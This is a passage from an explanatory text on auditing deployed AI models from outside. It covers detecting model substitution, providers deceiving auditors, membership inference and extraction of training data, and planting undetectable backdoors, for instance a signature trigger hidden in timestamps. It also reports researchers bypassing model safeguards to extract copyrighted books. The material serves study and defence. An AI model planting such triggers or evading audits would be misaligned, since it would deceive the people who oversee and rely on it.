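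The p-value of 0.016 is valid only if the hospital chose this one prompt in advance. If it tested 20 unrelated prompts against a threshold of 5%, an unchanged model would set off at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 prompts, the threshold falls to 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.016 no longer counts as a detection. Repeating one test every week causes the same problem, with two or three false alarms a year. The hospital can treat an alarm as provisional and check it with fresh March answers, but it cannot collect more January answers once the January model has gone. It should therefore store far more answers at the start than it needs then, perhaps 1,000 for each prompt.

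For longer texts, the examiner needs a distance between two collections of writing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matches. If *s*₁ is the average similarity of two answers within the first collection, *s*₂ the average within the second and *s*₁₂ the average across the two, the distance is

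*s*₁ + *s*₂ − 2*s*₁₂

If one model wrote all the answers, they are as similar across the collections as within them, so the distance is close to zero. As before, shuffling the labels gives a p-value. The method averages over all the prompts, so the examiner runs one test instead of 20.

### When a public reference exists

The most informative test compares a served model's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can get these reference answers by running the published weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of the 31 differed from those of Meta's weights. Each test used 20 or 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, and cost less than a dollar.

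The outputs of some of these endpoints differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have. A failed test does not prove that a company cheated, because the company may have compressed the model or set up word sampling incorrectly. Even when an endpoint's answers differed, its accuracy on coding problems sometimes differed little. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and did not share the results with any company before publication.

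A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the genuine one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several detection methods against such tactics. Classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's did no better than guessing. Asking a model its name was unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it give a different one. Gao and colleagues' test usually missed compression in the smaller models.

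Honest providers run the same model with different system prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is), so an overly strict test will wrongly flag them for substituting another model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, the examiner calculates how improbable each answer is under a genuine copy of the model and finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very improbable. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the whole batch, whereas a substitute model adds scattered outliers.

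With 200 requests, this method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. On short answers, adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected none of the main substitutions at that rate of substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which software tools a model chooses for a task, and reports that this distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

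The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the typical answers of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers stress that a fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) warns that a reseller can also fool such checks by training a weaker model to imitate the expected fingerprint. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or a documented distributor.

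### Closed models

A closed model has no public reference copy, because the developer keeps the weights. The hospital can compare the service in March with the service in January, or the developer's own service with a cloud company's, and learn whether the two differ, but not whether either is the model described in the developer's published tests. If the developer had served a model that was cheaper to run from the first day, every later comparison would show no change.

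Users have to take the developer's word for the version name that comes with each answer, as they do for the change log. None of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* gave outsiders a way to trace an answer back to the version the developer had evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 does not specify which dated version the company tested. Anthropic comes closest, since it names a fixed version that customers can request, but they still cannot verify that they are getting it. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware that certain code ran on certain data, could let them verify this, but only if the developer adopted it.

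Detecting that a served model has changed has become very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints that return word probabilities, asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test at the same frequency. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

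Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. It looks for prompts where two possible next words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which word it picks. The paper reports costs 30 times lower than existing methods. The hospital's question about the blood test works on a similar principle, because a model that always answered yes could change a good deal before anyone noticed.

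After an alarm, the hospital should measure the error rate again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers block each update until it passes their own safety and performance tests, but they can do this only if the developer announces the update and keeps the old version running while they test. The hospital should therefore ask for both advance notice and continued access to the old version in its contract. It should also get written permission to test, because six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

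### What answers reveal about the design

Word probabilities can also expose part of a model's architecture. Before choosing each word, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the model's size. The model multiplies the list by a fixed table to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 words or more. If the list has *h* numbers, every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of the table. An outsider can therefore find *h* by collecting sets of scores until each new set is a combination of earlier ones.

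In 2024, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson showed that outsiders could recover the hidden dimension of commercial models, and even the final weight matrix. These details are a small part of the design and reveal nothing about the training data. They are also of limited use for checking which model is being served. A different hidden dimension would show that the provider had changed the model, but many models share the same dimension.

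Services did not provide complete sets of scores, but researchers reconstructed them using a setting that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then removed or restricted that setting. This protects a developer's design from competitors, but outsiders lose evidence they could use to check the model. In March 2025, OpenAI was still returning probabilities for the 20 most likely words, while Anthropic returned none. That September, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. Whatever the reason, the minimum makes hourly monitoring more expensive.

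### Passing an audit and then changing the model

A developer could pass an audit with one model and then serve another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* The developer answers an auditor's yes-or-no questions using one model and later replaces it. The new model must give the same answers to those questions, since the auditor could repeat them, but its other answers can differ. The auditor wants to know how much the share of yes answers differs between two groups of people. An audit is manipulation-proof if no permitted replacement could change that difference by more than a small, agreed amount.

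If the company's models can fit any pattern of answers, random sampling provably protects the auditor at least as well as any other way of choosing questions, even one that bases each question on the previous answers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible cases in each of two groups, and the auditor checks 1,000 from each and finds equal rates of yes answers. The company could then answer yes to all the remaining cases in one group and no to all those in the other, creating a gap of 90 percentage points without contradicting any audited answer.

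No useful model would behave like that, but the researchers proved a similar result for models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and remain mostly accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. Yan and Zhang had shown earlier that an auditor who knows what type of model the company uses may need fewer questions. Outsiders often don't know the type, and calculating the reduction is impractical for large models. A random sample still measures the model that answered it, but the theorem means that a single audit guarantees little about what the company serves afterwards, so the auditor has to come back with new questions.

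A company that can recognise the auditor can change the answers the auditor receives without replacing the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that when Japanese regulators searched Meta's advertising library for scams, Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts that turned up. In an audit of 400 cases divided equally between two groups, a company could hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups by changing only two answers.

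They propose making the company answer a much larger set of cases first. The auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. To hide the gap, the company must falsify many more answers, so the auditor is more likely to catch a false one by including cases whose correct output is already known.

The hospital could not impose this procedure as a regulator could, but it can get much of the same protection by choosing which drafts to check after the model has written them. The model will produce about 1,670 drafts a month for real patients. If the hospital picks 100 of them at random at the end of each month for two doctors to mark, the developer cannot know in advance which ones will be marked.

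## Finding out what a model was trained on

The hospital's fourth question is whether the developer trained the model on the exam questions in its advertisement or on patient records. Suppose a billing contractor once held 10,000 of the hospital's old discharge summaries and later sold some of its text to AI developers. The model's developer will not say whether it bought any of that text. The hospital can only look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the summaries.

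### How membership inference works

Membership inference means testing from a model's behaviour whether a given text or other record was in its training data. In an early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a program to tell a model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. They tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services, using hospital discharge records among other data, and found that a model's predictions could reveal whose records it was trained on.

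Tests of whether a language model was trained on a text usually start with the probability of each token. As the model processes the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the examiner records the probability of the token that actually follows. The text's loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. For example, if three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, their logarithms are −1.61, −0.11 and −0.69, which average −0.80, so the loss over those tokens is 0.80. Training raises the probability of the training text, so texts the model was trained on tend to have a lower loss. The examiner sets a threshold and flags every text whose loss falls below it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) presents this as the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues devised.

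The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A more lenient threshold raises both. The AUC, which the Michigan researchers used for the sepsis model, summarizes the two rates across all thresholds. Here, members take the place of the patients who developed sepsis.

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 100 of the contractor's 10,000 summaries (1%) are members, meaning they are in the training data, and the hospital's test catches 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 17% of the flagged summaries (20 of 119) are members. If a summary is not flagged, its chance of being a member falls only from 1% to 0.8%. If half the summaries were members, 95% of the flags would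 be right. But the hospital does not know what share are members, which is part of what it wants to find out.

### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

The false-positive rate of 1% was also an assumption. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. An examiner would have to train many models the way the developer did, but without the text in question, and count how often the test flagged the text anyway. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

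The usual substitute is to run the test on texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. These texts are surely not in the training data, but they also mention later events and may differ in topic and style. A hospital's summary from 2022 might be more predictable to a model than one from 2026 only because the hospital has changed its template and preferred drugs. The examiner therefore needs texts that are certainly outside the training data but otherwise similar to the suspected ones. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces these differences, but it only tests texts from that period. Developers also report cutoff dates inaccurately, and may have collected a source long before the official date.

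Another proposal is to check whether a model assigns a published text a higher probability than its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was not trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that the developer trained it on the book itself, though some authors have cited this ability in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

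The hospital is in a better position than a novelist to find out whether a model was trained on its documents. Few websites quote its discharge summaries, and its archive holds other summaries that the contractor never had. If the hospital sent the contractor only the files of patients with odd record numbers, the files with even numbers would make an almost ideal comparison group, as long as none of them had leaked some other way.

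### Experiments with known training data

Two studies from October 2026 measured how well membership inference works when researchers know which texts were in the training data. Both used OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared texts from nine parts of OLMo 2's training data with similar texts from outside it. They rejected an outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They also matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. To check the matching, they trained a classifier to separate the groups by their words alone, without using OLMo 2, and it did no better than chance.

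They then ran 18 attacks on models of four sizes. One of the simplest attacks had the highest AUC, 0.68. It divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed file size, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. The 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples averaged only 0.58. When the researchers used members not matched to the non-members, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, in either direction. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression attack by 0.31. Success on unmatched groups is therefore poor evidence that an attack detects membership.

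In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens. They replaced a tiny part of the data with one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The Allen Institute had already released a model from the same stage, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements. The researchers could therefore compare each document's score under their model with its score under the released model, which had not been trained on it.

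The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and was inserted once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, but the average difference was only about 2% per token and varied widely. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught 3.8% of members. If the hospital's test did no better, it would flag fewer than 4% of the member summaries at that false-positive rate.

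Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised the share to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. The gains were largest for short texts, while the rate for scientific papers was only 12.5%. Discharge summaries are also short, which may help the hospital. But outsiders have no nearly identical model to use as a reference for a commercial one, and without a reference model the best attack had an AUC of 0.566.

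*Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) reports that even strong membership inference attacks, which often need too much compute to run on large language models, stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings. Many decisions about whether a single text was in the training data depended so much on randomness in training that they were indistinguishable from a coin flip.

Repetition makes detection much easier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of scientific papers that appeared in the training data once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because most repetition levels had only about 100 pairs. A patient's summary might appear in a training set once, whereas an exam question copied by revision websites might appear dozens of times.

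### Testing a whole collection

The hospital could also test whether the developer used the contractor's collection at all. This approach, called dataset inference, works because small gains that are useless for judging one document add up over many. With their near-twin as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a significance level of 5%. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model.

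The comparison texts have to be of the same kind as the texts being tested. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the inserted text, and the model got better at predicting such papers even when the researchers had never inserted them. This improvement was larger than the extra one a paper got from being inserted itself. When the researchers compared 13 papers they had not inserted with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A bigger sample would not have prevented this error. Similarly, training the model on another hospital's summaries would make this hospital's summaries more predictable. Comparing summaries that have odd record numbers with those that have even ones would cancel that effect, but comparing summaries with news articles would not.

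The figure of 13 pairs also applies only if every suspected document was in the training data. If only 1% were, the average gain would be 100 times smaller and the hospital would need about 10,000 times as many pairs, or more than 120,000. With 10,000 pairs and an equally good reference model, it could expect to notice the sale only if roughly 3.5% or more of the summaries were in the training data.

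A hospital that wants to warn patients needs a list of names. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, propose a way to limit the expected share of mistakes in such a list. The examiner first scores *n* texts that are known to be non-members. If *r* of them look at least as much like members as a suspected text does, that text gets a p-value of

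(1 + *r*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The examiner multiplies the p-values by the estimated share of non-members among the suspects and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If there are *m* suspects and the examiner tolerates a share *α* of mistakes, the list ends at the last position *k* where the adjusted p-value is at most *kα/m*.

When the target was for no more than 5% of identifications to be false, 4.94% were false on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But the method misses most of the training texts when the target is strict. In tests on the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, it found no more than about 6% of them with a target of 10%, and 86% when the researchers allowed half the identifications to be false.

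The hospital's list would probably be empty. With 999 known non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With 10,000 suspects and a target of 10%, the method would list no summaries unless about 100 of them reached that value. With an empty list, the hospital would at least avoid sending 99 mistaken warnings.

Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the training cutoff as the known non-members, which brings back the problem of mismatched groups. In their Wikipedia data, the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from after 2023. The tests therefore included no old articles that the model had not seen, which would be the easiest texts to mistake for training data.

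### When the service returns only text

Most of these tests need the probability of every token in the examiner's text, which many closed services do not provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The researchers give the model the first half of a text and ask it to continue, usually 50 times. For each continuation, they calculate the share of the real second half that is covered by runs of words also found in the continuation. They combine these shares into one score, for example by taking the highest, and flag the text as probable training data if the score exceeds a threshold.

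This worked well for GPT-4 when the researchers compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, with an AUC of 0.84. When they compared old and recent versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Much of the success in the first comparison may have come from differences in topic and date. But the second comparison is very demanding, because a model that has memorised an old version of an article can often reproduce parts of the new one.

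This method would be hard to use on discharge summaries because many end with the same standard advice. A model could match "repeat blood tests in two weeks" without having seen any of the hospital's files, so the hospital would again need its even-numbered records for comparison.

### Texts planted to mislead the test

Someone with a stake in the result can also manipulate the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) considers an honest developer who collects text from the web, where anyone can post. It counts a text as a member if the training data contains that text or a close variant, such as one that shares seven consecutive tokens with it. An attacker can post text that just fails to count as a variant but affects the model almost as much as one. A disgruntled author could use such texts to make it look as if the developer had trained on a book that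 was never in the data. Text that only just counts as a variant can make a real member look like a non-member.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open models, on data with planted texts of both kinds. The best test's AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.089, so it was wrong far more often than right. Dataset inference also failed. Its p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for members and fell from 0.952 to below 0.001 for non-members. The researchers also proved that when such planted texts closely imitate the effect of real ones, a test that works better on clean data is more vulnerable to them. They did not try the attack on a model's initial training, which would have cost far more. The hospital's private files are less exposed to this attack than public text, because an attacker would need to know what the files contain.

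### Making the model repeat its training text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. Reproducing a long, distinctive passage is much stronger evidence that the model was trained on it than a low loss is, because the chance of the model producing it by luck is negligible. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as one of three sound ways to prove that a developer used a text.

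*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly. They had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

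| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The longest matching passage, from Gemini, had 9,070 words. Extracting Gemini's share of the book cost $2.44, against about $120 for Claude's. These are the best results from different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. They could not get any of the four models past the opening of one novel, *The Duchess War*. The book may still have been in the training data, because models memorise only part of that data.

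Counting only exact copies would miss much of what a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examines passages from three public-domain books. For one passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, the largest Llama 2 model had a less than 0.1% chance of reproducing the text exactly, but a 41% chance of reproducing it with at most five small edits.

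Even when a model reproduces a text exactly, some doubt remains about what the developer trained it on. According to Mangaokar and colleagues, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can complete texts that were not in their training data, even when the data shared no short runs of words with those texts. The methods included training on versions of a text with tokens missing at regular intervals or with the case of some letters changed. Coincidence is still not a plausible explanation for 9,000 words of Harry Potter, but the training data may have held altered copies or fragments rather than the book itself.

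If the model completed one of the hospital's summaries with 100 words of unusual medical history that were not in the prompt, the hospital would have strong grounds to demand an explanation. It should not expect this for most patients, because text that appears only once in the training data rarely leaves a clear trace. For the same reason, failing to extract anything would not rule out that the developer trained on the summaries.

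### Marks planted in advance

A data owner can avoid the problem of the missing comparison group by planting a canary, a random string that serves no purpose except detection. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the owner checks how probable the model finds the true number and ranks it among all the alternatives. If there are *N* possible numbers and the owner makes an accusation only when the true one ranks in the top *k*, the false-positive rate is at most

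*k* ÷ *N*

For any model, at most *k* of the *N* numbers can rank in the top *k*. If the model never saw the chosen number, the random draw was independent of the model, so the chance of drawing one of those *k* is at most *k/N*. The owner does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data. But the draw must be truly random, and the number must not influence other pages that the developer collects, so a meaningless string in a page's hidden code works better than a catchy phrase.

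The hospital could give each contractor its own nine-digit reference number and print it on every document in the batch. The number would then appear thousands of times in any training set that included the batch, which would make it much easier to detect than a single summary. The hospital could also use it to identify the contractor that passed the files on. If the service returned no probabilities, the hospital could ask for the number in 1,000 different ways, and a model that was not trained on it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Reference numbers would not help with files that the contractor has already sold.

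A watermark spreads the signal through the wording. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when producing the text. A model trained on that text may then favour green words too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about nine would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. They report that tests can detect watermarked training data even when it makes up only 5% of the training text. This method suits machine-generated text, but a hospital should not let a secret key influence the words in a patient's record.

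### Exam questions in the training data

The advertised score of 85% raises a similar question, which is more likely to be answerable. Shi and colleagues found that GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, was far easier to detect in training data than ordinary text. The attacks that worked reasonably well overall had an average AUC of 0.88 on these problems. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the five best attacks scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Other purpose-built mathematics problems were also easy to detect, but forum posts about mathematics were not. Medical exam questions might be similarly easy to detect, but the study did not test any.

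A test set also usually comes as a file with its questions in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, by Oren and colleagues (2024), uses that order to detect whether a model was trained on the file. If the order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. An examiner could compare the published order with 999 random shuffles. If the model gave the published order the highest probability of all 1,000, the p-value would be 0.001. The shuffled versions provide the comparison, so the method needs no separate set of non-members. But it needs token probabilities, and it can miss overlap if the developer shuffled the questions or collected them one at a time from different websites.

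If the hospital can see only the model's answers, it can test the model on new questions. Suppose its doctors write 1,000 that match the public ones in topic and difficulty, and the model scores 79% on them, six percentage points below its score on the public questions. The 95% interval for the gap is about 2.6 to 9.4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The model may have been trained on the public questions, or the new questions may be slightly harder than intended. The hospital could check whether they are harder by giving both sets to doctors who have seen neither. The score on the new questions matters more to the hospital's decision than the cause of the gap.

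### Inclusion, absence, consent and licence

The methods differ most in how well they can show that a text was in the training data, though none can show that it was absent.

| Method | Evidence of inclusion | Evidence of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one text | Weak, unless the text appeared many times | None of practical use |
| Dataset inference | Good for a collection, given matched non-members and a close reference model | At best, a sign that the developer used only a small share |
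| Extraction | Strong for the passage or something derived from it | None, since most training text cannot be extracted |
| Canary or watermark | Strong for the marked text, with a known false-positive rate | Weak, since the mark may leave no trace |
| Order-based test | Strong for a test file in its published order | Weak, since shuffling hides the overlap |
| New exam questions | Suggestive | A similar score suggests that any overlap did little to inflate the result |

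None of these methods can establish whether a developer had a licence or consent to use the data. If one developer bought a licence for a book and another downloaded a pirated copy of the same text, their models could behave identically. Even if the hospital proved that its summaries were in the training data, it would still need contracts and correspondence to find out whether the contractor had the right to sell them and what the patients had agreed to.

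Someone who has the training data can much more easily check that a document is absent from it. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 words or more that matched their documents, and removed 156 documents that overlapped. The developer of the hospital's model could run the same search for the 10,000 summaries and the 1,000 exam questions, but the hospital would have to trust the developer's result.

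## Searching for hidden faults with and without inside access

The hospital's fifth question is whether the model has hidden unwanted behaviour. Suppose someone who helped to train the model made it recommend one company's blood thinner in its drafts whenever a patient's notes contain a certain string of characters. The model works normally on all other notes, so it passes the hospital's test of 2,000 drafts, and the monthly checks find nothing until someone who knows the string starts putting it into notes.

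### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If the string appeared by chance in one set of notes in a million, a test of 2,000 drafts would have a 0.2% chance of including it, and the hospital would encounter it about once every 50 years. But whoever planted the backdoor can decide how often the string appears from now on, so its rarity in past notes doesn't show how much harm it could do.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical unless the trigger is very short. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than six years. Testing every twelve-letter string at that rate would take three million years.

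### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical search, however clever, can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but the company could keep a secret method for changing any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

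The method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it answers as before.

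The hospital's notes could hold the signature in timestamps recorded to the thousandth of a second and still look normal to a doctor. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so the last three digits of 52 timestamps would be enough to hold it.

The first theorem covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. For every method of training a classifier, there is a way to plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect through queries alone. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the work does not grow explosively as the keys and inputs get longer. Even an efficient examiner who could query both the original and backdoored models could not find a single input on which they differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help the examiner construct another.

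The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The weights would help an examiner only a little. They might reveal that the model contains a signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it. But without the secret key, the examiner could not produce an input that passes the check.

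The second theorem describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from an examiner with the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a simple network with one hidden layer, fills that layer with random numbers, and trains only the step after it. A dishonest trainer can draw those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and otherwise follow the method exactly, using the customer's own data. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

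Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems so hard that they use them to design codes meant to withstand quantum computers. If the cryptographers are right, no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

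The second theorem does not cover large language models, which have many layers and train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the secret pattern could survive further training. The first theorem's method is more worrying for the hospital, because a check can be added alongside an existing model regardless of how that model works. A developer that runs a language model on its own servers could put the check in ordinary software around it. Even an examiner with a perfect copy of the weights would need the code that runs the service to find it. These results do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that any developer has planted one.

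Since detection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A customer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but they prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that the usual form of further training changes nothing. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the answers. This defeats triggers that are small compared with the noise, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger.

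The hospital can do something similar by tidying the notes before it sends them. Rounding timestamps to the minute and removing unusual characters and spacing would destroy a trigger hidden in the formatting, but not one made of ordinary clinical words, such as an unlikely combination of two diagnoses. The hospital's best protection in that case is the doctor who signs the draft and can ask why the patient suddenly needs a blood thinner.

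### What each kind of inside access adds

Most faults are not protected by cryptography, and inside access may help to find them. Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access, but leave open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs much more. A language model accepts so many inputs that an examiner limited to queries has to guess which ones matter, and tends to find only the kinds of failure they thought of. Such an examiner also cannot study the parts of a service separately. If the service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and a filter is easy to remove. A developer who learns the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

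Gradients make the search for failures more efficient because they show how small changes to an input would raise or lower the chance of a particular output. An examiner looking for notes that make the model omit an allergy could use gradients to choose promising edits instead of trying them at random. The search is harder with text than with images, because words cannot change by tiny amounts, but several methods get around this. They often find strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of. Outsiders can get some of the same benefit by running the search on an open-weight model and trying the results on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

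An examiner with access to a model's activations can look for signs of what the model represents, as in the earlier example of the user's politics. They can also change the activations directly, which makes it easier to provoke some failures that are hard to provoke with any input. So if the examiner pushes the activations in many directions and the model still reports every allergy, that is better evidence that the fault is absent than a search through inputs that finds no failure.

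Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Developers use it to suppress harmful abilities, but fine-tuning on a few new examples can bring them back. Examiners try this to learn what a model could do if someone stole or modified it.

Documents and code mainly save examiners from wasted effort. If the developer's internal tests already covered drug doses, the examiner can concentrate on something else. The developer may have run experiments for weeks to find its fine-tuning settings, and an examiner who has those settings doesn't need to repeat the experiments. The training data lets examiners trace a fault to its source and look for text that someone planted to create a backdoor.

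The main objection to inside access is that examiners could leak the model or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Examiners could analyze the model through a software interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300-plus inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Contracts could hold examiners to the kind of confidentiality that financial auditors already accept. They add that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

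Google raised a different objection in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Examiners who have a model's weights can also still run every black-box test, so they do not have to choose between the two approaches.

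This shows that inside access allows more kinds of test, but it doesn't show how many more faults examiners would find.

### Auditing games

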